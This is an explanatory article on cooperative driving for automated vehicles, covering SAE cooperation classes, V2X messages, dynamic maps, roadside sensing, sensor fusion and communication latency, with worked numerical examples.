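# Cooperative driving among automated vehicles through shared spatial information infrastructure

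## What is cooperative driving, and why would an automated vehicle need it?

In cooperative driving, vehicles exchange messages with each other or with roadside equipment and adjust their movements in response. A message may carry a vehicle's position and speed, the objects its sensors have detected, or the path it plans to take. The engineering society SAE International calls the automated form "cooperative driving automation" and defines it in standard J3216. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), lists the technology's aims as safer traffic, better flow and easier road operations. Automated vehicles already carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so the question is what messages could add.

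### A blind corner

A building may hide the crossing road from a car approaching a junction at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). If the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/8 metres while braking, where v is its initial speed in m/s. It therefore needs 5.6 m plus 15.4 m, or about 21 m, to stop.

If the building hides the crossing road until the car is 12 m from the point where the two paths meet, and a cyclist appears at that moment, the car brakes but still reaches the meeting point at about 30 km/h. To be able to stop within 12 m, it has to approach at no more than 8 m/s (29 km/h), the solution to 0.5v + v²/8 = 12. It has to slow down this much every time, because it cannot detect from behind the building whether the crossing road is empty.

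A sensor on a pole at the corner has a constant view of the crossing road. If the car is still 21 m away when it receives the sensor's report that the road is clear, it no longer has this reason to slow down. The sensor's only contribution is to provide this information 9 m earlier, which is about 0.8 s at 40 km/h.

The car without the sensor is still safe, but it is slow. SAE explicitly cautions in J3216 that nothing in the document implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe, and the corner example supports this. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, describes the same trade-off more generally. Road users cannot observe the route another driver has chosen or how hard that driver is willing to brake, so they drive more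 slowly and wait for larger gaps, which makes traffic as a whole less efficient.

Cooperation therefore mostly lets an automated vehicle drive less cautiously, and "need" is a strong word for that. The safety argument is stronger where driving cautiously enough is impractical. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked truck 4 m ahead. By the same formula, a car would have to slow to 4 m/s (14 km/h) past every parked truck to be sure of stopping in time, and few passengers or following drivers would tolerate that for long.

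### Levels, radios and messages

Another SAE standard, J3016, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5. At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it controls both, while a human driver supervises. At Levels 3 and 4 the system does all the driving under defined conditions. A Level 3 system can still call on a human to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no human fallback within its conditions, such as a fixed route. A Level 5 system does all the driving without a human fallback and isn't limited to defined conditions.

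A connected automated vehicle is one that also sends and receives messages about traffic. Engineers call this communication V2X, for vehicle-to-everything, because the other party may be a vehicle, a pedestrian's device, a network or the roadside. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); ITS Framework; Terms, Symbols and Abbreviations; Release 2* (2026) distinguishes direct V2X from networked V2X. Direct messages go straight from the sender's radio to the receiver's, while networked messages pass through intermediaries such as a base station or the internet. A roadside unit is a fixed radio station by the road, often joined to sensors and a computer. At the blind corner, it would broadcast what the sensor on the pole detects.

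Three European message types recur throughout the subject:

- The cooperative awareness message (CAM) is a vehicle's regular report of its own position, speed and heading.
- The collective perception message (CPM) lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected.
- The maneuver coordination message (MCM) carries planned or requested paths, so that vehicles can adjust to one another.

American standards have counterparts under other names; the sensor data sharing message, for instance, does the work of the CPM.

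Vehicles send CAMs between one and ten times a second, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Guidance for day 2 and beyond roadmap* (2019), a plan by an association of vehicle makers, suppliers and research organizations. But a cyclist without a radio sends none, so a car that receives no CAMs from the crossing road cannot assume that road is empty and must still slow to 29 km/h for the corner. A CPM from the roadside unit can include the cyclist, who needs no equipment.

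### Four classes of cooperation at the same corner

J3216 sorts cooperation into four classes, A to D, according to what the parties exchange and how far the exchange binds them. To illustrate the differences, suppose a van on the crossing road is 24 m from the meeting point and moving at 8 m/s, while the car is 33 m from that point and moving at 11.1 m/s. If both keep their speed, they will reach it in about three seconds.

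Class A is status sharing, which SAE paraphrases as "Here I am and what I see". The van's own CAM, or a CPM from the roadside unit, gives the car the van's position and speed long before the building stops blocking the view. Almost any road user can take part, and FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded project's taxonomy, includes pedestrians and cars with human drivers among the possible senders. With this information the car can calculate that the two may collide, but it can't tell whether the van will cross its path or turn off first.

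Intent sharing, Class B, supplies that. The van broadcasts the path it plans to follow, with times attached ("This is what I plan to do"). The path turns away before the meeting point, so the car can hold 40 km/h. Drivers share intent far less precisely with turn signals, the everyday example in the US Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases*.

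Suppose instead that the van intends to drive straight across. In Class C, agreement seeking, the car can propose that the van slow to 6 m/s, so that it arrives after about four seconds, when the car has already passed. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes this from Class B, in which a vehicle that shares intent describes only its own plan. A vehicle that seeks agreement may also propose a plan for another vehicle. The van can accept or refuse. ETSI describes several forms of reply, from a plain yes or no to rounds of counterproposals among several vehicles. A vehicle may also accept tacitly, by changing the path it broadcasts. Agreement does not guarantee that a vehicle will follow the agreed plan, so each has to keep driving competently whatever the other does.

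Class D is prescriptive: "I will do as directed". The roadside unit gives the van priority and instructs the car to reach the meeting point a second and a half later, without any negotiation between the vehicles. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this depends on a prior understanding that a vehicle will follow certain commands in certain circumstances, and the party in command may be a transport authority or a fleet's operations center. ETSI points out that a red traffic light already works in much the same way. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) gives a fuller example, in which roadside equipment directs automated vehicles as they merge.

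The classes are separate from the automation levels, but a vehicle's level limits which classes it can use. Even a Level 0 car can broadcast its status. Classes C and D are for vehicles at Level 3 or above, because at Levels 1 and 2 the driver can override the system at any moment and break any arrangement the car has made by radio.

### Day 1, Day 2, Day 3

European industry more often speaks of "days", or phases of introduction. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's roadmap begins with Day 1, in which vehicles and roadside units share their own status and warn of hazards such as a stationary vehicle or an approaching ambulance. In Day 2, they also share information about objects that sensors have detected, such as a pedestrian or cyclist hidden behind a corner. In Day 3 and beyond, vehicles share planned paths and coordinate maneuvers such as merging. Each phase keeps the earlier services,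 so new cars still send messages that older cars can use.

The days match the SAE classes only roughly:

| What the parties exchange | SAE class | European phase | Main European message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position, speed and heading | A | Day 1 | CAM |
| Detected objects | A | Day 2 | CPM |
| Planned paths | B | Day 3+ | MCM |
| Proposals and replies | C | Day 3+ | MCM |
| Instructions | D | Day 3+, loosely | MCM |

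The match in the last row is loose because, in the roadmap, roadside infrastructure mostly offers individual advice on speed or lane, which a vehicle could decline. Classes B and C share a phase because in 2019 the consortium could not tell whether services based on intent alone would be deployed before those that involve negotiation.

The rows also overlap. SAE counts the timing of a traffic signal as a form of intent, yet broadcasting it is a Day 1 service. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) reports that ETSI has more recently allowed the newer version of the CAM to carry the sender's planned path, about once a second. Vehicles can thus share Class B information through a message designed for Day 1, without waiting for the MCM.

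That shortcut may matter because the MCM is late. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still in standardization at ETSI, and the model cars in that study used a substitute. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, June 2026) places most real deployments in Classes A and B. Much of the research on intersections aims at Classes C and D and has rarely been tested outside simulation.

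### Seeing more, knowing intent, taking instructions

The phrase "shared spatial information infrastructure" comes from Okada and Omae's *Study on Cooperative Driving of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2016). In their method, vehicles share their intended path and speed through a common store about once a second, and each vehicle then decides for itself how to drive. The method fits Class B of J3216, which first appeared four years later. More broadly, shared spatial information is any data tied to a place and a time that several vehicles can use, including the road map, the state of the signals and objects found by sensors.

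The infrastructure Okada and Omae propose is closer to a noticeboard than to a network of cameras or a control tower. The three solve different problems, so a claim about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Roadside cameras can detect people and vehicles that a building at the corner hides from an approaching car. FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* describes a demonstration at a 2025 transport congress in Atlanta, in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a stopped emergency vehicle. A roadside camera detected the pedestrian, a roadside unit broadcast the detection, and an automated car coming up behind the emergency vehicle yielded without a direct line of sight to the pedestrian. This required no negotiation and no transmission from the pedestrian.

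Even with every status and perception message available, a vehicle cannot predict with much certainty the exact maneuvers that others have planned, according to ETSI's study. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated how this affects lane changes on a highway where a car can ask another in the next lane to brake gently for one second to let it in. When cars predicted the surrounding traffic by assuming constant speeds, 57% of these coordinated lane changes succeeded at a density of 15 vehicles per kilometer per lane. When cars shared their intent, 85% succeeded. At a density of 25, the figures were 41% and 79%. Almost all the failures came after the cars had agreed on the lane change, when the surrounding traffic moved differently than predicted.

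Those gains are probably near the top of the range. The simulation computed the shared paths with the same model that moved the vehicles, so the plans that cars received were mostly correct, whereas real drivers and software change their plans. Assuming constant speed is also a crude way to forecast motion. Assuming constant acceleration did no better, but a predictor trained on real traffic might, which would reduce the gain from sharing plans. That sharing plans helps is more certain than how much it helps, because a vehicle's own plan is a better guide to what it will do several seconds from now than its position and speed.

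When a car takes instructions, another computer decides what it should do. A roadside computer that directs the car through the junction must see the crossing road and predict what the van will do, and the van may have a human driver and no radio. The roadside computer therefore faces the same difficulties of perception and prediction as the car, and it is also responsible for the plan. The car still keeps some control. In the system that Mizdrak and colleagues built at an intersection in Braunschweig, Germany, the roadside computer sends complete paths, and each car runs its own safety checks before following one.

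## How is a shared picture of the road built?

A car can use a pedestrian's position or a van's planned path only if it can place them on the road ahead at the right time. A shared picture therefore starts with a map, to which vehicles and roadside units add what they detect. Software has to identify which reports refer to the same object.

### The dynamic map

SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research program on automated driving, calls its version a "dynamic map". SIP-adus' *ダイナミックマップとは* ("What is a dynamic map?") describes it as a set of rules for linking data that many organizations hold, rather than a single file. The base is a precise three-dimensional road map, and other data refer to it by place, time or an identifier. In *Overview of SIP Dynamic Map Research and Development for Automated Driving*, Fukushima and Ogawa (2018) sort these other data by how they change. Semi-static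 data describe scheduled events, semi-dynamic data describe current conditions, and dynamic data follow changes in real time.

The table's update rates for the two fastest layers come from trials on Tokyo's waterfront in 2021 and 2022, which Hiyama and Minakata (2023) describe in *Establishment and Utilization of Traffic Environment Data*.

| Layer | Examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Lanes, road surface, three-dimensional structures | When the road changes |
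| Semi-static | Planned roadworks and restrictions, regional weather forecasts | With each new schedule or forecast |
| Semi-dynamic | Accidents, congestion, local weather | Every minute for congestion by lane, every 5 minutes for rain |
| Dynamic | Traffic signals, nearby vehicles and pedestrians | Every second for signals, every 2 seconds for an emergency vehicle |

The slower layers are useful because onboard sensors reach only about 200 m and detect only what physically exists, so lidar cannot detect a lane closure that starts in an hour.

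Linking means giving each event a position that the car can find on its own map. In the Tokyo trials, a server used data from cars on an expressway to locate the tail of a traffic jam in each lane, then converted that location into map coordinates or a distance from a reference point on the map. On one run, the feed put the tail 3.2 km along the route, and the test car reached the jam at 3.3 km. ISO (2025) has since published TS 22726-2, a specification for linking dynamic data to static maps. According to the scope text in BSI's *Logical data model of dynamic data*, the specification takes its contents from existing standards and gives them precise relative locations.

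### The Local Dynamic Map

A car at a junction needs only the part of this data about its surroundings, which it can keep in a Local Dynamic Map (LDM). ISO's *State of the art of Local Dynamic Maps concepts* (2015) defines an LDM as a data store inside a vehicle, roadside unit or other station that covers a limited area of interest. In the design from SAFESPOT, a European research project, this area is centered on the vehicle and moves with it.

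SAFESPOT's LDM also has four layers, but they differ slightly from those of Japan's SIP-adus. The second layer holds fixed features that mapmakers have not yet added to the digital map, whereas the second layer in SIP-adus holds schedules. SAFESPOT's third layer holds temporary conditions such as weather and traffic, and its fourth holds the fastest-changing data, such as the positions of other road users.

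An LDM also has to delete old entries and handle contradictions. For instance, a CPM may report a pedestrian on a stretch of kerb where the car's own lidar detects nobody. ISO advises comparing who issued each piece of information, how and when they produced it, how accurate it is, how it was transmitted, and where it is valid. In 2015, ISO still considered the LDM's rules for deciding such conflicts incompletely specified. The fusion software described below now does much of this work for objects on the road.

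### Where to put the sensors

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a junction where a building hides her from an approaching car. A roadside sensor can help only if it has a clear line of sight to her, and trees, signs and parked trucks can block its view as easily as a car's.

In *A five-year bet that cars and roads should talk to each other*, Tsukada and Javanmardi (2026) explain how their laboratory at the University of Tokyo used simulation to compare sensor positions at the Gan-ken intersection in Kashiwa-no-ha, Japan. The intersection is on the route of an automated bus that uses roadside detections at another junction. The researchers built a three-dimensional model from laser scans of the intersection, including its buildings and trees. They placed a virtual lidar at each of four candidate positions and traced its beams as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles moved through the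 scene. The lidar had a range of 200 m and a field of view 60° wide and 22° high. The resulting heatmap showed the probability of detecting a person standing in each square meter.

The existing lidar on the southwest corner covered the bus's east-west direction well, but foliage blocked part of its view at the southern edge. A position on the east footpath complemented it. With all four lidars, pedestrian coverage reached 80 to 100% across the whole walking area.

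The researchers recommended only two of the four, keeping the existing lidar and adding the one on the east footpath, so the 80 to 100% figure describes a larger installation than they proposed. The figure also mainly reflects lines of sight, and rain or detection software errors could lower it in practice. A pedestrian missed in an 80% spot may be detected at the next scan, a tenth of a second later, but a tree that blocks one scan will often block the next.

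### From a pedestrian to a message

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) describe a complete system for detecting and reporting the pedestrian. They built it at a public intersection in Dresden, Germany, equipped with lidar, radar, and ordinary and thermal cameras. They also used a second site in Ingolstadt.

Each type of sensor first produces its own detections. Lidar measures a cloud of points, and software draws a three-dimensional box around the points that belong to the pedestrian. An image detector draws a flat box around her in each camera picture. Radar gives her horizontal position and measures her speed directly from the Doppler shift.

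Tracking software then links successive detections of the pedestrian into one track with an identity number. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter. It predicts her next position from her last position and speed, then moves the prediction part of the way toward the new measurement, going further when the measurement is more reliable. The filter also keeps an estimate of its own error, called the covariance matrix, which later steps need.

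Next, the roadside computer merges the tracks from its different sensors. VALISENS gives more weight to the camera when classifying her as a pedestrian, to the lidar for her size and to the radar for her speed. It then recalculates the probability that she exists and drops her from the list if it falls below a threshold. The mobile sensor pole in the Braunschweig trial works similarly, with a camera and lidar. To comply with privacy law, Mizdrak and colleagues stored no raw images, and the pole sends only the list of objects.

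The list travels in a CPM. Neumann (2024), in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers*, names the five containers that the message format defines. For this pedestrian they would hold roughly the following:

| Container | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Originating vehicle | Nothing, because the sender is a roadside unit |
| Originating roadside unit | Information about the sender that a receiver needs to interpret the rest |
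| Sensor information | The types of sensor and their fields of view |
| Perception region | The parts of the road that the sensors cover |
| Perceived object | When and where the sensors detected her, and optionally her speed, heading, size and type |

At a blind corner, the perception region may matter most, because an object list without pedestrians could mean either that the crossing road is empty or that no sensor covers it. ETSI's *TS 103 324* (2023), the standard for the CPM, includes perception regions so that receivers can identify unoccupied parts of the road.

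The standard also uses separate numbers for how likely the object is to exist, how likely it is to be a pedestrian, and how accurate its position and speed are. ETSI generally states accuracy at a 95% confidence level. If the position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the message therefore gives about 1 m, and the receiving software has to convert this back to a standard deviation.

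### Raw data, learned features or object lists

The roadside unit could send its raw lidar data as well as a list. If a tree partly hides the pedestrian, the roadside lidar and the car's lidar may each record too few points to detect her, but their combined points might be enough. Sharing raw data lets the car combine them, but it requires far more radio capacity than sending only a list.

As a compromise, the sender can transmit learned features, which are arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from sensor data before it decides which objects are present. These can retain faint evidence that an object list would lose. But Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* that sending dense feature maps from several viewpoints quickly exhausts the bandwidth. SparseCoop, which won the competition's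 detection and tracking contest, instead represents each object by a set of learned features and a box with its position, size, speed and heading. A car can use another sender's features only if its own network can interpret them, and Hao and colleagues note the lack of standard protocols for this.

Object lists are small and work with any make of sensor or software. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) write in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* that European and American standards use them because radio spectrum is scarce. But if the sender's software misses a pedestrian, the receiver cannot detect that pedestrian from the list.

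Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, found little sign under realistic conditions that sharing features gives better detection than sharing object lists, though in principle it should. They used V2X-Seq, a set of real recordings from a car and roadside sensors, and gave the software only the position data that a car would have while driving. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed vehicles and false detections. A detection counted only if its box and the true box overlapped by at least 70%. Object lists raised the score by 1.0 point over the car's own lidar, while three feature-sharing networks changed it by between −1.0 and +0.8 points.

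The main cause was misplacement. When the researchers used the corrected positions supplied with the recordings, the gain from sharing object lists rose from 1.0 to 7.4 points. Sharing features still has some advantage when the positions are good. After retraining with better positions, a feature-sharing network scored highest of all the methods when a 50% overlap was enough to count as a correct detection.

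### Matching and fusing

Suppose the car has come around the building and can detect the pedestrian itself. It now has two tracks of her, its own and the one from the CPM. The software converts the received position into the car's coordinates and uses her speed to estimate where she is now. It then matches tracks that seem to belong to the same object, usually by distance. A "greedy" method pairs the two closest tracks, then the next closest, and so on. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

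Once the tracks are paired, a weighted average can combine them. Suppose the car's estimate of her distance has a standard deviation of 1.0 m and the roadside unit's estimate has one of 0.5 m. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, which gives 1 for the car and 4 for the roadside unit, or 0.2 and 0.8 when scaled to add up to one. If the car puts her 20.0 m ahead and the roadside unit 20.5 m, the fused distance is 0.2 × 20.0 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 20.4 m. Its standard deviation is 1/√(1 + 4), or 0.45 m, which is lower than that of either estimate alone.

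This calculation assumes that both errors average out to zero, which isn't true if a clock is wrong. If the roadside clock is off by 100 ms, the position of a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is wrong by only 14 cm, but that of a car travelling at 50 km/h is wrong by 1.4 m. Because the roadside position has a weight of 0.8, the car's fused position shifts by 1.1 m, while the stated standard deviation remains 0.45 m. The typical error is now √(0.45² + 1.1²), or about 1.2 m, so the car's own estimate, which is typically off by 1.0 m, would have been more accurate.

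A single comparison would not reveal the problem, because even with perfect clocks the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 m. A gap of 1.4 m is therefore unremarkable unless it recurs in the same direction for many vehicles.

The average also assumes that the two errors are independent. If two messages reach the car by different routes but are both based on the same roadside detection, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the formula gives 0.35 m even though the second message adds no information. This could easily happen, because ETSI allows an LDM both to store received CPMs and to supply data for new ones.

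Covariance intersection is a more cautious method for tracks that may share errors. It also combines the estimates according to their uncertainty, but it chooses the weights so that the result is never presented as more precise than the inputs justify, however strongly their errors are related. For a single distance, it adopts the more precise estimate, here the roadside's, with its uncertainty of 0.5 m. It helps more in two dimensions, when one sensor measures distance well and another measures sideways position well. It does not protect against the wrong clock, so in the example of the car at 50 km/h, it would adopt the full 1.4 m error.

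### Ghost vehicles

Larger errors can also put two tracks of one car so far apart that the software doesn't pair them, and the car appears twice. Mohammadisarab and colleagues call the duplicate a ghost vehicle. They simulated a four-lane highway on which half the vehicles shared object lists, and counted a vehicle as detected if its estimated position was within 5 m of its true position.

Without messages, a car detected about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, because others blocked its view. With perfect messages, it detected 98%. When the senders' satellite positions had an error with a standard deviation of 2 m, detection fell by only about three percentage points, but one ghost appeared on average. When the sensors were also very noisy, there were four ghosts and detection fell to about 75%, still well above the 50% that the same sensors achieved without messages.

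Adding senders does not necessarily solve this. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of connected vehicles from zero to 100% in a related simulation. As the share rose, detection improved, but the position error of nearby, correctly detected vehicles increased. Some ghosts appeared even with accurate data. The matching rule forbids pairing two tracks from the same sender, so if one track joins the wrong group, another may be left over and count as a separate vehicle.

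These simulations probably exaggerate the number of ghosts. The noisy sensors' errors had a standard deviation of 5 m at a distance of 100 m, as large as the limit for a correct detection. The fusion software also had no memory, whereas a real system could wait for an object to persist for several frames before braking for it. But the simulations also assumed perfectly synchronized clocks, which would hide the kind of error in the 100 ms example.

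### Finding the offset from shared objects

*Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues) lists clock drift, irregular timing and network delay as causes of misaligned sensor data. Good engineering can limit these errors. *The Tokyo Waterfront City Area Field Operational Tests* (Tsuda, Yoshino and colleagues, 2023) reports that the clocks in the trials were off by at most 20 ms, enough to misplace a car at 50 km/h by 0.28 m. But a car may receive messages from a roadside unit that another organization maintains, and it has no direct way to check that unit's clock or calibration.

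Traffic can reveal errors in the shared picture, because any vehicle that both sides detect should have the same position in both lists. If the roadside map is shifted, all the vehicles appear shifted by the same amount in the same direction. If the clock is wrong, each vehicle appears shifted along its own path in proportion to its speed, so parked cars stay in place.

In a simple case, two cars are enough to separate a map error from a clock error. Both drive at 50 km/h, one east and one west. In the roadside list, the eastbound car appears 1.9 m too far east and the westbound car 0.9 m too far west. The average shift is (1.9 − 0.9)/2 = 0.5 m east, which is the map error. The remaining 1.4 m for each car is in its direction of travel and corresponds to a clock error of 100 ms. If both cars drove east at the same speed, the two errors could not be separated.

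*Spatio-Temporal Alignment between Cooperative Sensor Platforms* (Schäfer, Böker and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method that does not require objects to be paired in advance. It surrounds each locally detected object with a hill of probability that peaks at the object's estimated position. The software then searches for the spatial correction that places the received objects as high on these hills as possible. Because the local objects have tracks, the software can also move the hills forward or backward in time to search for the clock error. The method considerably reduced the distance between matching objects in recordings from an intersection in Ingolstadt.

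In the Braunschweig trial, engineers first calibrated the roadside sensors with surveyed cones and set the clocks by satellite time. Software then used this method to correct the remaining error. Mizdrak and colleagues evaluated the trial by ride comfort and by communication and computing delays, so it is unclear how much the correction helped.

Other groups calibrate roadside sensors using a vehicle with a known position as a moving reference. *Spatiotemporal Automatic Calibration of Infrastructure Lidar* (2025) used a car with precise satellite positioning, driven past the sensors at a four-way intersection. The calibration was less accurate for cameras than for radar and lidar. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) estimated a roadside radar's position and clock offset by comparing its detections with those from a connected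 vehicle's lidar and with satellite positions. Pairs of radar and lidar detections more than 4 m apart were rejected.

Methods that rely on shared objects fail when there are none. Sun and colleagues found no shared object in 38% of roadside messages in the V2X-Seq recordings. These cases matter because a roadside unit is most useful when it detects what the car cannot. But the position error drifted slowly, so an estimate from a few seconds earlier was still useful. Their software, CoMET, tracks the error with a Kalman filter, keeps the last estimate when no shared object is available, and applies it to every object in the message, including those hidden from the car. This raised the detection score by 3.45 points over uncorrected object lists, averaged over several message delays.

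The exact size of that gain depends on imperfect reference data. The corrections supplied with V2X-Seq are zero for 28% of the messages in the test set, almost always because there was no shared object to calculate one from. Many of the other corrections appear to have hit an upper or lower limit. CoMET still improved the results when measured against two other references, so the benefit itself looks solid.

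### How much does the fused picture improve?

Wan and colleagues report that VALISENS improved awareness of pedestrians by up to 18% compared with sensing from the vehicle alone, based on road tests in which they labeled more than 2,400 frames by hand. They also tested the method on V2X-Seq. The table gives average precision for pedestrians, with a required overlap of 50%.

| Test | Car before fusion | Car's own sensors fused | With other vehicles or roadside units |
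|---|---|---|---|
| Road tests | 55.57 | 65.25 | 65.75 |
| V2X-Seq | 23.60 | 24.83 | 30.86 |

In the road tests, the score rose by 18% from the first column to the last, but almost all of the gain came from combining the car's own sensors, and cooperation added half a point. The share of pedestrians detected was about 98% in all three cases, so the roadside units could add few hidden pedestrians. The pedestrian tracking score fell from 0.487 before fusion to 0.363 with cooperation.

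V2X-Seq gives stronger support for cooperation, because roadside data added six points to what the car's own fused sensors achieved. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends mainly on how much the car cannot detect for itself. In that case, the average benefit over ordinary driving may be a poor guide to the benefit at a blind corner.

VALISENS also includes a monitor for faulty cameras. The researchers repeatedly heated and cooled cameras and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so they concentrated on faults that affect the image immediately, such as dirt, ice or fogging on the lens and permanent defects in the image sensor. A neural network examines each image and identifies the type of any fault so that the fusion software can respond. Wan and colleagues give its accuracy as over 97%, but that figure is for the most accurate of the four models they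 compared, which scored 97.2%. They chose a model that scored 96.7% because it worked better on unfamiliar data.

A further test on the road showed why such a monitor is needed. The detection score was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of it, based on 50 to 60 samples per condition. A roadside camera with a leaf on its lens would probably miss many pedestrians and leave them out of the object list it sends. An approaching car could then treat the crossing as empty, unless the roadside unit also removed the affected area from the perception region in its CPM.

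## How fast and how reliably must the information arrive?

An accurate object list helps only if it reaches the car in time. The delay and loss the car can tolerate depend on how it uses the list. Information that is a second old is usually good enough for choosing a speed for a junction ten seconds ahead, but a car travelling at 40 km/h goes another 11 m before it starts braking for a pedestrian if the information arrives a second late.

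### Three routes for a message

The shortest route is direct radio, which two incompatible technologies provide at around 5.9 GHz. The older one, IEEE 802.11p, is a form of Wi-Fi called ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC in the United States. Each radio checks that the channel is free before transmitting and, if it is busy, waits a short random time. Receivers do not acknowledge broadcasts, so the sender cannot detect which cars missed one.

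The newer technology, cellular V2X (C-V2X), comes from 4G and 5G telephony. Its direct link, called the sidelink, divides the channel into small slots of time and frequency. When no base station assigns the slots, each car picks some that appear free and keeps them for a while. This method suits regular messages better than sudden warnings.

A message can also travel through the mobile network. NPL, Britain's National Physical Laboratory, notes that 802.11p does not extend to outside networks, while cellular technology offers both the direct and the network route. The network reaches cars far beyond the range of direct radio, but the message passes through more equipment and shares capacity with other users' traffic.

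The third arrangement is a server that many vehicles write to and read from, usually over the mobile network. Okada and Omae proposed a common store of this kind. In *VAST* (2026), the car's software queries a dynamic-map server for objects in the car's own lane and inside intersections, then merges the results with the car's lidar and camera detections. One upload can serve many readers, and each car downloads only what it requests. But the information has to travel to the server and then to the reader, and it may sit on the server until the next query. The *VAST* experiment leaves out network delay, lost packets and stale entries, so it can measure only the benefit of a server without these problems.

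### Once a second or ten times a second

Between messages, a receiver has to predict where other road users are. If it assumes constant speed while the sender brakes or accelerates at a rate a, its position error after t seconds is ½at². For a van that brakes at 4 m/s², the error is 2 cm after a tenth of a second and 2 m after a full second. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second and 1.4 m in a full second, which may put her in a car's path.

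Emergency braking, following another vehicle closely and matching tracks from different sensors need about ten messages a second. One message a second is enough for decisions that allow several seconds, such as choosing an approach speed, making room for a merging vehicle or leaving a lane that is closed ahead. If the message contains a planned path, the receiver does not have to extrapolate the sender's movement as long as the sender follows that plan.

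However, a vehicle may change its plan after posting it. The van at the blind corner might post a path that turns off before the meeting point, then switch to one that goes straight on. The store may hold the old path for another second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 m. The car needs 21 m to stop, so if it relied on the store alone, it would have to be ready to act 32 m before the meeting point. Within those 32 m, it has to rely on faster messages or its own sensors.

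How often a vehicle sends cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) depends on how it is moving. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026) summarizes the rules. A vehicle sends a new CAM when it has moved 4 m, changed speed by 0.5 m/s or turned by 4° since its last one, and otherwise once a second. At a steady 40 km/h, a car covers 4 m in 0.36 s and so sends about three CAMs a second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.5 m/s every eighth of a second, so the rate rises to as many as eight a second. Other vehicles therefore receive more frequent updates when they can no longer assume that the car's speed is constant.

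### Where the milliseconds go

End-to-end latency is the time from a sensor's reading to the vehicle's first physical response. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down this latency for a prototype at the Institute of Science Tokyo, in which a roadside computer detects road users, decides what the car should do and sends it commands. The last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels during each step.

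| Step | Time | Share of total | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside perception | 28.8 ms | 16% | 0.40 m |
| Radio link to the car | 8.5 ms | 5% | 0.12 m |
| Decision | 42 ms | 23% | 0.58 m |
| Vehicle response | about 100 ms | 56% | 1.39 m |
| Total | about 179 ms | 100% | 2.49 m |

A radio link twice as fast would save 6 cm. Faster actuators, or a controller that starts braking sooner after a command, could save much more.

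Yu and colleagues measured the 8.5 ms over ordinary campus Wi-Fi and started timing only after the car had connected. A car arriving at an unfamiliar junction would first have to find and join the network, whereas 802.11p and the sidelink let it receive broadcasts without joining one. The budget also starts with the sensor's reading, so it excludes the wait for that reading. With a lidar that scans ten times a second, the wait to record a pedestrian's first step can add up to 100 ms, or 50 ms on average.

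Delays inside the car can be much longer than the radio delay. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports measurements on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle took 522 ms on average to get from perception to decision, and 369 ms of that was spent passing data between parts of its software. This is more than forty times the radio delay in Tokyo. With a different method of passing data, the average total fell to 290 ms, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.2 m less before reaching a decision.

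### How many cars fit on a channel

A radio link stays this fast only while the channel has spare capacity. *Roadside-assisted Cooperative Planning using Future Path Sharing for Autonomous Driving* (Hirata, Tsukada and colleagues, 2021) estimates the load from cars that share their planned paths with a roadside unit. Each point on a path needs a latitude, longitude and time, at 4 bytes each, so a path of 120 points takes 1,440 bytes and just fits in a 1,460-byte packet. Sending ten such packets a second takes 1,460 × 8 × 10 bits, or about 117 kbit/s.

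Their method uses three streams per car: the path the car broadcasts to its neighbors, the path it sends to the roadside unit, and the adjusted path the unit sends back. Together they take 350 kbit/s, so a 6 Mbit/s channel has room for 17 cars before overhead. Packet headers, security signatures and pauses between transmissions also take capacity. If they left 60% of the channel for the paths, the limit would be ten cars.

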